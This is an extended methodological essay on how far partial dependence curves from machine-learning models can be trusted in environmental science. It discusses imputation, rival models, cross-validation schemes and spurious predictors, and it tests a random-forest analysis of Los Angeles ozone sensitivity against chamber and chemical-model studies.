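Instruments fail, and many modelling programs require a value in every cell. Analysts often fill the gaps with the column average, which can give an irrelevant predictor a nonzero slope even in a linear model. Suppose the response equals NO2, both NO2 and CO have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and CO has no effect. If 30 percent of the NO2 readings are missing at random and the analyst replaces them with the mean, a linear regression gives slopes of 0.65 for NO2 and 0.43 for CO, instead of 1 and 0. More records would not correct these slopes, because CO would still be the only information about the true NO2 level in the filled hours.

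Trees can treat the filled hours differently because those hours all share one NO2 value. If the NO2 instrument fails mainly at night, when ozone is low, the filled hours have average NO2 and low ozone, and the curve may dip at that average.

Predicting each missing NO2 reading from CO restores the correct slopes in this linear example. But the filled values lie exactly on the line relating the two pollutants, so the data appear more certain than they are. It is better to draw several plausible values for each gap, given everything recorded in that hour, including the response, and refit the model to each completed table. The spread of the resulting PD curves then includes the uncertainty from the gaps. Deleting incomplete records avoids invented values but changes the mix of hours over which PD averages, which can change the curve when inputs interact.

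### Rival models of nearly equal accuracy

After selecting the inputs and dealing with gaps in the data, an analyst still has to choose a model, and several may predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set consists of the models whose error is within some margin, often 5 percent, of the best model's.

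Models whose RMSE is within 5 percent of the best model's can have very different partial dependence curves. Suppose ozone has a standard deviation of 20 ppb and the best model leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained, which gives an RMSE of 11.0 ppb. A rival with an RMSE of 11.5 ppb has a mean squared error 12.3 ppb² larger. If an input has a linear effect and is independent of the others, an error of δ ppb per standard deviation in its slope adds δ² to the mean squared error, so δ can be as large as 3.5 ppb. If the best model's slope is 3.5 ppb per standard deviation, the models within the margin can include one with a flat curve and another with a curve twice as steep as the best model's. If the other inputs predict the plotted one with a correlation of 0.9, they can compensate for most of the error in its slope, and δ can reach 8 ppb.

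Parr and Wilson fitted a random forest, boosted trees, a linear regression and a neural network to the same 10,000 records of New York apartment rents, and the PD curves for the number of bathrooms differed starkly. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) likewise reports a pair of models with similar performance whose dependence plots mostly contrasted.

One response is to average the curves. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek, 2025) used a program to fit up to about 20 models to each of 35 datasets, then averaged the PD curves of those within 5 percent of the best. On a forest fire dataset, 21 of 22 models qualified. The best model's curve for temperature declined slightly, while the average curve rose clearly. When nearly every model qualifies, the inputs may predict so little that the models hardly differ in accuracy, and the best model's lead is weak evidence for its curve.

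Cavus and colleagues also drew a confidence band around each average curve by resampling the models. In 15 of the 29 datasets with more than one qualifying model, the band contained less than 70 percent of the best model's curve. They interpret this as a sign of how much a single model leaves out, but the low coverage also depends partly on the number of models. The band shows the uncertainty of the average, so it narrows as the set grows, even if the individual curves disagree as much as before. With two models, resampling picks the same one twice half the time, so the band runs from one curve to the other and contains both. In five datasets with exactly two qualifying models, coverage was 96 percent or more. Plotting every model's curve shows the disagreement more directly.

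Cavus, Biecek and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms*, fitted 100 random forests to resampled versions of a survey of 34,646 Brazilian adults and plotted the range that contained the middle 95 percent of their PD curves. They call these forests a Rashomon set, but they set no accuracy threshold and used only one algorithm. The range therefore measures variation between training samples, as in the refitting procedure, and gives little indication of how a different kind of model would behave. Software is beginning to make broader comparisons routine. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) describes a tool that shows the three most important inputs of a reference model beside the three that most near-optimal models select.

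Cavus and colleagues point out that choices made before fitting, such as how to fill missing values, also create rival models. An analyst of ozone data could fill the gaps in two ways, fit a random forest, boosted trees and a smooth model to each version, and draw all six PD curves for NO2. If all six fall by about the same amount, the fall does not depend on those choices. If they differ, the data and the accuracy margin do not determine how NO2 affects the prediction.

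Agreement between models is weaker evidence about the atmosphere, because an unrecorded common cause, such as the stagnant air in the earlier example, biases every model fitted to the same table. Models can also share a technical fault. For example, tree ensembles may all produce a curve that flattens at high temperatures. Adding a smooth model can reveal the flattening, but detecting the unrecorded cause requires measurements that are not in the table.

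## What predictive accuracy does and does not show

People often defend a PD curve on the grounds that the model behind it predicts well. They argue that the model could hardly have predicted records left out of the fitting without capturing the process that produced them, so its response to each input must resemble the real one.

Predictive accuracy limits how wrong a model can be about the average response under conditions like those in the test, because squared error on new records includes the model's squared distance from the conditional mean surface. If a model explains 95 percent of the variance in records drawn at random from the same population, that squared distance averages at most 5 percent of the variance. Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2023) write in *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models* that a model must predict well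 before anyone can learn about a process from it, but that accuracy alone does not prove the model has captured the true causes.

Accurate predictions on held-out records do not show that a model has captured the underlying process. In environmental data, a held-out record is often nearly a copy of one in the training set, so it may not test how the model handles new records. Even a model that has missed the process may predict truly new records accurately.

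### Near copies in the test set

Analysts usually measure accuracy by cross-validation. They divide the records into groups called folds, often ten, fit the model to all but one, predict the remaining fold, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. In random cross-validation, they assign records to folds at random.

Environmental measurements tend to resemble others made nearby or shortly before. The ozone level at 3 p.m. is usually close to the level at 2 p.m., and soil in one pit is much like soil 50 metres away. *Performance evaluation and hyperparameter tuning of statistical and machine-learning models* (2018) says to expect over-optimistic scores from random splits because the training and test data are similar in this way.

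Suppose ozone at a monitor depends only on hourly noise and a weather pattern that changes at random every week. The pattern contributes a variance of 80 ppb² and the noise 20 ppb². An analyst fits a random forest with the date as its only input. If the test set is randomly chosen hours, the training set contains other hours from the same weeks, so the forest predicts roughly each week's average and R² is about 0.8. If the test set is a whole week, the forest predicts the average of a neighbouring week, which has an unrelated pattern. The expected squared error is then 80 + 80 + 20 = 180 ppb², compared with 100 ppb² for always predicting the overall mean, so R² is −0.8.

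The score of 0.8 correctly describes how well the forest fills a one-hour gap in a week that the monitor recorded, but it is not evidence that the date affects ozone. The forest would score about as well if the date were replaced by any other input that identifies the week, such as a slowly changing soil temperature.

Blocked cross-validation leaves out whole regions or periods instead of random records. One way to form the regions is to cluster the records by location, as the 2018 paper does.

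### Scores under random and blocked tests

In an extreme case, Asif, Asif and colleagues (2026), in *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan*, fitted several models to 414 rows of wheat and maize yields with pesticide use, temperature and soil properties, and then found that only 46 of the rows were independent. The temperature file held nine readings for each year, so joining it to the yields had produced nine rows for every crop-year. With a random 80/20 split, the chance that a test row has none of its eight copies in the training set is about 2 in a million. XGBoost could in effect look up a test row's yield, because the pesticide figure identified the year and the soil values identified the crop.

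Sweet and colleagues used maize yields simulated by LPJmL, a vegetation and crop model, so they knew how the data were generated. The yields covered about 30,000 grid cells worldwide over 54 years. A random forest used 37 climate variables to predict how far each cell's yield departed from its trend. For the final test, they withheld six later years and two whole regions. LPJmL applies the same equations everywhere, so a forest that had recovered them should have lost little accuracy in new places and years. They repeated the test with a second crop simulator, pDSSAT.

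*A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025) reports a milder case, PM2.5 measurements and a hybrid model built on a Gaussian process. The scores from all these tests are:

| Data | Measure | Random cross-validation | Blocks held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punjab yields | R² | 0.994 | −0.20 (whole years) |
| Maize yields from LPJmL | R² | 0.82 | 0.40 (years and regions) |
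| Maize yields from pDSSAT | R² | 0.62 | 0.25 (years and regions) |
| PM2.5 | Correlation | 0.79 | 0.69 (regions) |

In the PM2.5 study, random cross-validation overestimated accuracy but led to the same conclusions about the models' relative merits as the other scheme. In Punjab, however, it hid that the models were nearly useless for a new year. On a longer table without duplicates, covering 1990 to 2024, a straight line fitted to each crop's yields over time had an error of 0.29 tonnes per hectare in held-out years, while every model without the year as an input had an error between 0.84 and 1.06.

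A model can score well even when its PD curve for pesticide use is meaningless. Recorded pesticide use fell by exactly 989.2 tonnes every year from 2001 to 2013, which suggests interpolation rather than measurement. Yields rose over the same period, so a model could use the pesticide values to infer the year. Its PD curve would probably show the highest yields at the lowest pesticide use, as if spraying less produced more grain. Asif and colleagues checked the current release from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which flags 27 of its 35 annual pesticide values as imputed. With these figures, the apparent gain in accuracy from including pesticide use disappeared.

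### The objection that blocked tests are too harsh

Some statisticians think blocked tests overstate prediction error. Suppose an agency has 500 monitors scattered at random over a country and wants to map ozone between them. Most places on the map have a monitor nearby, and so does a randomly held-out monitor, so random cross-validation tests the model on the same task as mapping. Holding out a whole province tests it on a harder task, because many of the predictions are farther from a monitor than any the map needs.

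*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) supports this objection by reproducing and extending a 2021 simulation study by Wadoux and colleagues. Spatial cross-validation severely overestimated the map's error when the training points were randomly or almost randomly distributed. Later simulations by other groups gave the same result, except where the training points were tightly clustered. In the simulated landscapes of *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023), however, spatial cross-validation generally estimated error better than random folds did, especially with a buffer, a strip of excluded records around each test block.

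These results conflict less than they seem to, because the right test depends on where the training points lie and where the model will make predictions. *kNNDM* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to choose folds so that held-out records are about as far from the nearest remaining record as points on the map are from their nearest training record. Such folds should be close to random where monitors cover a region evenly and resemble blocks where monitors cluster in cities.

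The objection is sound for maps, but a sensitivity analysis requires the model to predict what happens when an input changes. An analyst who lowers NOx in every record needs predictions for air that no monitor has sampled, possibly even at a site surrounded by monitors. Random cross-validation may therefore estimate a map's accuracy fairly without supporting the curve. For example, the forest that predicts ozone from the date fills gaps well, even though changing the date would not change the ozone.

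### Paintings and other meaningless predictors

A model can score well even when its predictors have no connection to the response. Fourcade, Besnard and Secondi (2018), in *Paintings predict the distribution of species*, modelled where 509 European species occur, once with real climate and terrain variables and once with predictors derived from paintings. Most of the painting models scored as good on standard evaluation measures, and some scored higher than the models with real variables. Testing on distant areas distinguished the two kinds of model better on average, but Fourcade and colleagues still advise great caution in interpreting the scores.

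Wadoux and Molnar describe a similar result in soil science. In a 2020 study, a complex model accurately predicted soil organic carbon from covariates unrelated to any known soil-forming factor. The study concluded that patterns found by such models are not a reliable source of new knowledge about soil.

The likely reason is that nearby points in a painting have similar colours, just as nearby places have similar species. Several paintings laid over a map of Europe give each area a nearly unique combination of colours. A flexible model can use this combination to identify the area, and then predict that a species lives there if it occurs nearby in the training data.

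Coordinates explicitly represent location, not a physical cause. Milà, Ludwig and colleagues (2024), in *Random forests with spatial proxies for environmental modelling*, weigh the opportunities and pitfalls of adding such inputs. A random forest that splits on latitude and longitude divides the map into patches and averages the records in each, so it can predict well between monitors. Beyond the monitored area, it can only return the value of a patch at the edge.

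Location inputs can also distort the PD curves of the real drivers. If temperature falls steadily towards the north, some trees will split on latitude instead of temperature. The forest then divides temperature's effect between the two inputs, as it did with NO2 and CO in the earlier example. The PD curve for temperature becomes too flat, even though random cross-validation may show that adding latitude improved the model.

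### How the choice of test changes an interpretation

Sweet and colleagues show that the validation scheme matters even when researchers want only to interpret a model and not to predict new places. They compared six ways of making the folds, including random assignment, consecutive years, and clusters of records with similar climate. Researchers often treat the scheme as irrelevant to interpretation. *Generalization and Feature Attribution in Machine Learning Models for Crop Yield* (2025) notes that many crop studies rank the drivers of yield without testing their models robustly on separate years or extreme conditions.

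In the first experiment, the forests had the same settings and inputs under every scheme and were nearly identical, but their permutation importances, calculated on the test folds, differed. Under random folds, sunlight in the third month before sowing was the fifth most important of the 37 variables. Under climate clusters it fell to the bottom third, and sunlight in the third month after sowing ranked fifth.

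The simulator's structure supports the second ranking. In LPJmL, weather before sowing can affect the crop only through water and heat stored in the soil, whereas sunlight during growth drives photosynthesis directly. When Sweet and colleagues removed all the weather variables for the third month before sowing, the forest's scores on held-out years and regions rose slightly. The importances under random folds may still describe the forest correctly, since it did use those variables, but they were a poor guide to the crop simulator.

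Holding out consecutive years lowered the score but hardly changed the ranking of the inputs, which had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking under random folds. When climate clusters were held out, the correlation was 0.71. Sweet and colleagues suggest that climate varies too little from year to year for the forest to have to extrapolate, while with clusters it has to predict in climates it was not trained on. Blocking by time or place therefore tests an interpretation only if conditions differ substantially between blocks.

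The choice of folds can change which model the analyst fits, but not the PD curve of a model that is already fitted, because PD does not use the measured response. In a second experiment, Sweet and colleagues used cross-validation under each scheme to tune the forest's settings and select 5 to 20 of the inputs. With random folds, the first input selected was rainfall in the third month after sowing, while with climate clusters it was sunlight in the second month after sowing. Sweet and colleagues did not draw response curves, but an input that one scheme keeps and another drops has a sloping curve in one model and no effect in the other.

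The forests tuned with climate clusters or consecutive years had a median R² of 0.42 on held-out years and regions, compared with 0.37 for those tuned with random folds. Tuning with spatial clusters produced much worse models, possibly because of the limit on the number of inputs. Blocking alone therefore does not guarantee a better model or curve.

### Conditions outside the record

Policy questions often concern a climate or an emission level that the data do not contain. Shirley, Mekonnen and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning models inaccurately predict current and future high-latitude C balances*, tested how boosted trees handle this problem. They used an ecosystem simulator, ecosys, to simulate the carbon exchanged between land and air across Alaska. They trained the trees on simulated data that mirrored the coverage of real measuring stations, then compared the trees' predictions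 for the whole state with the simulation. According to the research programme NGEE Arctic, the trees wrongly predicted that Alaska was a net source of carbon. Adding more training sites halved the bias, but the predictions for the 21st-century climate were still wrong.

Runoff under warming shows how every test on past data can miss such an error. Over many years, a river carries away roughly the rain that does not evaporate. Suppose evaporation rises by 0.05 mm a day for each degree of warming at constant sunlight, and by 0.02 mm a day for each extra watt of sunlight per square metre, and that days one degree warmer have, on average, 5 more watts of sunlight per square metre. A model given temperature but not sunlight will attribute both effects to temperature and estimate that evaporation rises by 0.05 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.15 mm a day per degree. If the climate warms by 3 °C with no more sunshine,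 runoff falls by about 55 mm a year, but the model predicts a fall of 164 mm.

Holding out whole years would not reveal this error, because warm days were also sunny in the held-out years. The model's reliance on that association would keep its predictions accurate in those years, even though it makes the model wrong about warming. A blocked test can catch a misleading association only if the association breaks down in one of the blocks.

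An analyst can use that fact to choose inputs. Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A data-driven method for identifying climate drivers of agricultural yield failure*, start from the principle that a causal driver should keep predicting in environments the model has not seen. Their method generates many candidate weather variables, such as averages over different parts of the season, and discards those that fail this test. They applied it to US maize yields from the same two crop simulators, training on about 30 years of the early 20th century and testing on more than 70 later years.

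The method chose from ten daily weather variables, including humidity and air pressure, which neither simulator uses. For each simulator, every driver it selected came from the variables that the simulator takes as input. Simple regression models with ten drivers predicted the share of grid cells with a failed crop in each later year, and their predictions had correlations of 0.75 to 0.91 with the true share. This is good evidence for a modified accuracy defence, which requires the model to predict well under changed conditions. A proxy could still pass if its link to the real cause holds in every environment tested, as the link between warmth and sunshine might.

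### Training a model to follow a known response

Another reply to these failures is to build prior knowledge into the model. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, do this with the PD curve itself. They train a neural network to minimise

(1 − λ) × (mean squared prediction error) + λ × (mean squared gap between the network's PD curve and a prescribed curve)

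where λ is between 0 and 1. The analyst needs to know only the shape of the prescribed curve, for example a + b ln(x). Training alternates between adjusting the network and re-estimating the constants a and b. The penalty can apply at the input values in the data or at evenly spaced values over a range that the analyst chooses, which may extend beyond the data.

In one test, Claes and colleagues trained networks to predict the pH of river water from alkalinity, geology and location, using only 25 to 100 basins from a dataset of over a million. Prescribing a logarithmic PD curve for alkalinity reduced the errors, most of all with the smallest training sets.

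They then trained only on basins with alkalinity below 250 microequivalents per litre and made predictions for basins above that level, where values typically reach 8,000. Networks penalized at evenly spaced values predicted nearly as well as in the ordinary test. Unconstrained networks did much worse, and networks penalized only at observed values did worst of all. The data are estimates for each basin, so the estimation method may have produced some of the logarithmic relationship.

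In a simulation with correlated inputs, networks trained on 50 records with the evenly spaced penalty predicted far better than unconstrained networks trained on 300. Claes and colleagues also tested a wrong shape, a square root instead of a logarithm, on data about the strength of concrete as it ages. The square root did not improve predictions within the range of the training data. Beyond that range, it helped almost as much as the logarithm, presumably because both curves keep rising at a slowing rate.

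The method improves predictions outside the data because the analyst supplies the shape of the response there. The network's partial dependence curve is therefore not evidence for that shape. The method suits a response that chemists already understand, such as pH against alkalinity, better than one that a study is trying to discover.

A PD constraint also applies only to the average prediction. In the earlier ozone function, 40 + 0.05 N (V − 20), the PD curve for NOx is flat, although NOx raises ozone when V is above 20 and lowers it when V is below 20. A constraint requiring a flat curve would accept both that function and a model that ignored NOx. Claes and colleagues propose constraining ICE curves as future work.

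### What a good score establishes

A PD curve can be read causally only if the model is close to the conditional mean at every input used to compute the curve. A good score on well-chosen held-out blocks is evidence of this, but only under conditions like those in the blocks. The altered records used to compute a PD curve may fall outside those conditions.

Small differences in accuracy are also a weak basis for choosing between curves. Wadoux and Molnar mapped soil carbon in France with a random forest and a linear regression, whose errors under random cross-validation were 21.19 and 21.65 grams per kilogram. Vegetation, soil and terrain were the most important groups of inputs in the random forest and the least important in the regression, which relied mainly on climate. At the two sites examined, the curves for elevation rose in a straight line in the regression but levelled off at about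 1,000 metres in the random forest.

Accuracy is not evidence for the other premises of a causal reading, and violating one of them sometimes improves accuracy, as in the earlier collider example. A blocked test also does not reveal a hidden common cause, such as stagnant air, that acts in every block. A poor blocked score is enough reason to reject a curve as a description of nature, but an analyst with a good score still has to defend the remaining premises.

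## Ozone and its precursors: fitted surfaces checked against chemistry

Los Angeles is a good place to test those premises, because chemists have measured how the area's air responds to added precursors. In January 2026 Zheng used a random forest instead of a chemical model to find out whether ozone formation in the city is NOx-limited or VOC-limited. Zheng altered the precursor values in monitoring records, ran the forest on them and plotted the predicted ozone in an EKMA-style diagram.

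### A random forest in place of a chemical model

The records are hourly readings of ozone, NO2, CO and PM2.5 from regulatory monitors in 2024 and 2025. The other inputs are the monitor's coordinates and the hour, weekday and month, each coded as a sine and a cosine so that 11 p.m. lies next to midnight. The data include no weather variables. Zheng filled each missing reading with the average of the five most similar records, trained a forest of 500 trees on the 2024 data and tested it on the 2025 data. The forest had an R² of 0.857 and a typical error of about 6 ppb.

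Testing on a later year avoids the near copies of training data that inflate scores under random splits. However, the score covers all hours and seasons, and hour of day was among the most influential inputs. Much of the explained variance is therefore the difference between night and afternoon, while the diagram uses only summer afternoons.

The monitoring data did not include VOCs, so Zheng used CO as a proxy because traffic emits both, and used NO2 as a proxy for NOx. Zheng took the records from noon to 5 p.m. in June to September 2024, multiplied NO2 by one factor and CO by another, each between 0.5 and 1.5, and averaged the predictions for each pair of factors. The result is a scaling surface, in which each record keeps its original location, time and PM2.5. Over much of the surface, predicted ozone responded more strongly to CO than to NO2. Zheng concluded that ozone formation was mainly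 VOC-limited and that cutting NOx alone might be insufficient or even counterproductive.

The rule behind that conclusion compares how strongly ozone responds to CO and to NO2, but a VOC-limited regime is usually defined by the direction of the NOx response. Suppose a 10 percent cut in CO lowers predicted ozone by 3 ppb and a 10 percent cut in NO2 lowers it by 1 ppb. The rule classifies this case as VOC-limited, even though cutting NOx lowers ozone. The surface would show that NOx cuts are counterproductive only if predicted ozone rose as NO2 fell.

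### The surface and the conditions for a causal reading

The altered records at the corners of the surface may fall outside the data. Halving NO2 while raising CO by half triples the ratio of CO to NO2 in every record, and the opposite corner cuts the ratio to a third. Zheng chose the range to avoid extrapolating far, and it is moderate for either pollutant alone, but each record's ratio varies ninefold across the diagram. Halving CO can also produce unrealistic values, because CO stays in the air for weeks or longer and even clean air arriving from the ocean contains roughly 0.1 ppm. An hourly reading of 0.15 ppm, for example, would fall to 0.075 ppm, which is below the clean-air level.

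The forest probably also assigns part of NO2's effect to CO, as in the earlier examples with these two pollutants. With 11 inputs, Zheng's software by default tries three, chosen at random, at each split, so CO is available without NO2 at about 22 percent of splits.

Hidden common causes are a more serious problem. Month and hour cannot distinguish a hot, still July afternoon from a cool, breezy one. Still air lets both CO and ozone build up, so they rise together even if CO has no effect on ozone. Ozone also affects the NO2 reading by converting NO to NO2. This reaction leaves the sum of ozone and NO2, called total oxidant (Ox), unchanged.

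These two processes can produce a VOC-limited surface in a NOx-limited region. Take four afternoon hours at one monitor, with breezy or still air and with few or many diesel trucks, which emit a lot of NO and little CO:

| Hour | Total oxidant (ppb) | NO2 (ppb) | CO (ppm) | Ozone (ppb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breezy, few trucks | 60 | 5 | 0.2 | 55 |
| Breezy, many trucks | 60 | 15 | 0.2 | 45 |
| Still, few trucks | 80 | 5 | 0.3 | 75 |
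| Still, many trucks | 80 | 15 | 0.3 | 65 |

The formula ozone = 20 + 200 × CO − NO2 fits all four hours exactly. In this formula, halving CO lowers average ozone by 25 ppb and halving NO2 raises it from 60 to 65 ppb, a response that looks strongly VOC-limited. But suppose that halving NOx emissions across the region would lower total oxidant by 15 ppb, to 55 ppb, and halve NO2 at the monitor, to 5 ppb. Average ozone would then fall to 50 ppb. The four hours give no information about that response because regional emissions were the same in all of them.

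The surface also holds PM2.5 fixed, although some of these particles form from the same precursors, so a real emissions cut would change them. A policy acts on emissions rather than on concentrations at a monitor. Afternoon ozone depends on what upwind sources emitted hours earlier, and the NO2 still present at 3 p.m. is only what has not yet reacted.

Zheng acknowledges several of these limits. The paper describes its results as conditional statistical sensitivities and notes that time variables cannot capture heat waves or day-to-day weather, that observed concentrations are not emission rates, and that the forest cannot fully replace chemical models. Its policy section still recommends prioritizing VOC controls, which requires reading the sensitivities as causal.

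### Adding NOx and VOC to captured air

Wu, Alaimo and colleagues (2024), in *O3 Sensitivity to NOx and VOC During RECAP-CA*, directly measured how ozone in Los Angeles air responds to added precursors. From July to October 2021 they ran transportable smog chambers in Pasadena, near the urban core, and in Redlands, about 90 kilometres further east and downwind. Each system had three clear plastic chambers of one cubic metre. Once a day, between 10 a.m. and noon, the team filled all three with outdoor air. They added about 8 ppb of NO2 to one chamber, a small amount of mixed ethylene, hexane and xylene to another, and nothing to the third. After three hours under ultraviolet lamps, they compared the ozone in each.

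The air was VOC-limited if the chamber with extra NO2 ended with less ozone than the untouched one, and NOx-limited if it ended with more. All three chambers started with the same air, so weather and upwind sources could not explain the difference. The experiment changed NO2 directly, whereas a fitted surface only simulates the change.

The median response in Pasadena was VOC-limited in every month. In Redlands it was VOC-limited in July, moved towards NOx limitation in August and was VOC-limited again in October. Wu and colleagues suggest that plants and evaporating chemicals release more VOC on hot days, which would explain the seasonal shift.

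The results also changed with the ozone level. Pasadena was VOC-limited on days when the highest 8-hour average ozone stayed below 70 ppb, the US standard, but on days above 70 ppb it was NOx-limited about as often as VOC-limited. In Redlands, more than 90 percent of days below 50 ppb were VOC-limited, compared with 56 percent of days above 70 ppb and 47 percent of days above 90 ppb.

Zheng's surface cannot show this split because it averages over afternoons chosen by month and hour. The average combines mild days with hot days above the 70 ppb standard, when regulators need to lower ozone. ICE curves would separate hot and mild days only partly, because the forest has no temperature input and makes the same prediction for both if their inputs match.

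The chambers have limits too, because they leave out dilution, mixing and deposition and test only late-morning air. The team added NOx, whereas a policy would cut it. Near the ridge between the regimes, an extra 8 ppb could push the air past the ridge and lower ozone, so the day would be classed as VOC-limited even though a small NOx cut would also lower ozone. Wu and colleagues report that the size of the addition had little effect on the results in earlier tests.

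They then used the measurements in a chemical model of the chambers and drew isopleths for each site. The measured and modelled regimes agreed on most days, and the exceptions were close to the ridge. The isopleths suggest that NOx would have to fall by about 40 percent before 95 percent of the days above 70 ppb became NOx-limited.

### Following air across the basin

Stockwell and colleagues included the transport that a chamber leaves out by building a box model that follows parcels of air from the coast to the same two cities in summer 2021. The parcels pick up emissions, react and mix with the air above as they move inland. The modelled ozone was mainly VOC-limited over the dense urban core and during peak ozone production in Pasadena. In the model, cutting NOx emissions by 25 percent made Pasadena NOx-limited in the afternoon, but with a different official inventory of VOC emissions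 this shift required deeper NOx cuts.

The box model also shows that CO is a weak stand-in for VOC. Human-made VOC added 13 ppb to Pasadena's average daily ozone peak, and VOC from plants added 9.4 ppb. Volatile chemical products such as paints, cleaners and cosmetics contributed 45 percent of the human-made part, fossil fuels 29 percent and cooking 26 percent. If these contributions can be added together, fossil fuels account for about a sixth of the ozone due to VOC. Most of the rest comes from sources that emit little CO, so CO readings cannot closely reflect their emissions.

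The worst days look less VOC-limited in a transport model of the whole basin. In *Comparison of Chemical Transport Model and Observation Derived Ozone-NOx-VOC Isopleths*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) drew one set of isopleths for 24 monitoring sites from 15 CMAQ simulations of the 13 highest-ozone days of 2016 under different emission levels. They drew a second set from a formula fitted to measured peak ozone and estimated emissions from 1980 to 2019. Both sets indicate that most of the basin changed from VOC-limited to NOx-limited around the late 2000s, while the urban core and the coast remained comparatively VOC-limited.

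Li and colleagues draw two lines on each diagram. Along one, a ton of NOx and a ton of VOC affect ozone equally. Along the other, a small change in NOx has no effect on ozone. Between the lines, cutting NOx lowers ozone, but cutting the same tonnage of VOC lowers it more. Researchers who call this zone VOC-limited and those who use the term only where cutting NOx raises ozone can classify the same city differently, even if they agree on its chemistry.

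The two sets of isopleths agreed well on the response to NOx (R² = 0.75) and poorly on the response to VOC (R² = 0.18). The isopleths based on measurements are an observational surrogate with emissions as inputs, and correlated inputs probably explain part of the disagreement. Their formula has six coefficients:

log(ozone) = β + a₁N + a₂V + a₃NV + a₄N² + a₅V²

where N and V are the yearly emissions of NOx and VOC. Both fell over the four decades. If V had always equalled kN, the formula would reduce to

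log(ozone) = β + (a₁ + k a₂)N + (a₄ + k a₃ + k² a₅)N²

and the record would determine only three numbers, however many years it covered. The real ratio did change, so the data say something about the other coefficients, but much of the diagram away from the historical path depends on the formula. CMAQ does not have this problem because the team could choose the emissions, although they found it less reliable near the coast. At Los Angeles International Airport, CMAQ's isopleth was NOx-limited at recent emission levels and the fitted one VOC-limited.

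### Traffic counts as inputs

A random forest can avoid some of the problems in Zheng's surface if its inputs describe activity instead of concentrations. Moore, Skipper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Impacts of Freight and Non-truck Traffic on NOx and Ozone Concentrations*, fitted a separate forest at each of 29 ozone monitors in the Los Angeles basin, using weekday data from 2018 to 2021. The inputs included truck and car counts, rail loads, ships in port, flights, and modelled weather, including temperature, sunlight, wind and the depth of the mixing layer. Ozone at a monitor does not affect the number of trucks, so it cannot distort the activity inputs as it distorts NO2.

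The team reduced all freight activity in the inputs by up to 50 percent and recorded the change in predicted ozone during peak hours from May to September. They assumed that freight affects ozone through NOx and hardly at all through VOC. They classed a site as VOC-limited if predicted ozone rose by more than 0.5 ppb and as NOx-limited if it fell by more than 0.5 ppb. The urban core and nearby downwind areas were mostly VOC-limited, while several sites south and east of San Bernardino were NOx-limited.

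Moore and colleagues checked these results against readings from weekends, when fewer trucks run and NOx is lower. The forests were trained only on weekday data, so the weekend readings were new evidence. Three of the 29 sites had opposite regimes in the two assessments. A scenario that reduced car traffic instead of freight resolved most of the mismatches, but it was chosen after the disagreement was known, which weakens this part of the check.

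The forests also predicted changes in total oxidant (ozone plus NO2), which a plot of ozone alone cannot show. At VOC-limited sites, less freight raised daytime ozone but lowered total oxidant. Part of the local rise is therefore ozone that NO would otherwise have destroyed, and the air that moves downwind carries less oxidant.

Some of the results are physically implausible. Flights at Ontario airport, in the east of the basin, appeared to affect NOx at nearly every monitor, probably because they rise and fall with overall freight traffic. No VOC-limited site changed regime at any level of cuts, although Stockwell and colleagues' box model changed Pasadena's afternoon regime with a 25 percent cut. A forest averages past records, so it cannot show a regime that the records do not contain. The test set was a random 30 percent of hours, so the overall R² of 0.88 for ozone may partly reflect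 the similarity of test hours to neighbouring hours in the training set.

### What the agreement confirms

Zheng's conclusion agrees with the chambers' median result for Pasadena, with the box model and with the activity-based forests for the urban core. Together these give strong support for describing central Los Angeles as VOC-limited on an ordinary summer afternoon. But Zheng applies that label to the whole city, and it does not fit the inland areas or many of the worst days.

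The agreement is weak evidence that the method works. In the four-hour example, still air and the reaction of NO with ozone produce a VOC-limited surface whatever the region's true regime. If the same happens with real data, the method would have given the right answer for Los Angeles even if the forest had learned nothing about how ozone responds to emissions. A stronger test would apply the method where other evidence points to NOx limitation, such as the sites south and east of San Bernardino. A NOx-limited surface there and a VOC-limited one for the urban core would be evidence that the forest can distinguish the two regimes.

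The chamber results also agree with the surface only on a category. They provide no evidence for the size of the predicted change, such as how many ppb of ozone a 20 percent cut would remove, because chamber experiments add fixed amounts of known compounds, while the surface scales a proxy.

Zheng's weekend comparison is better evidence than the fitted surface because the day of the week does not depend on the weather. Daytime ozone was higher on weekends. Wu and colleagues found the same in Pasadena in 2021, where NOx was 21 percent lower on weekends and ozone was 13 percent higher. The ozone difference was 38 percent in 2010, which suggests that the area is moving closer to the ridge. Lower NO on weekend nights also leaves more ozone in the air the next morning, so part of the weekend difference may not come from daytime production.

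### Small changes around an average hour in Beijing

*Ozone formation sensitivity study using machine learning* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) fitted random forests to data from one Beijing site for the summers of 2014, 2015 and 2016, with about 900 to 1,200 records per year. The data included measurements of individual VOCs and of the weather, which the Los Angeles random forest lacked.

Their isopleths show a mean-input surface, not partial dependence. They varied NOx and VOC from 0.9 to 1.1 times their averages in steps of 0.01, giving a grid of 441 predictions. The narrow range limits extrapolation. Predicted ozone rose with VOC and fell with NOx, and the regime moved from VOC-limited towards the transitional regime between 2014 and 2016.

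For 2015 they compared the forest with a chemical box model, which also gave a VOC-limited regime. The two models' daily peak ozone values differed by 15.6 percent on average. This figure compares ozone levels, not how ozone responds to its precursors. Even if ozone were exactly proportional to VOC, a 10 percent change in VOC would change ozone by 10 percent, less than the average gap between the models. The agreement on regime is more relevant, but it has the same weakness as in Los Angeles, because other studies had already found Beijing to be VOC-limited in summer.

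Zhan and colleagues also argue that cross-validation ensured their forest covered every ozone regime, because each record served for both training and testing. But cross-validation only reuses the available records, so if the site had few NOx-limited hours, the forest had little basis for predicting that regime.

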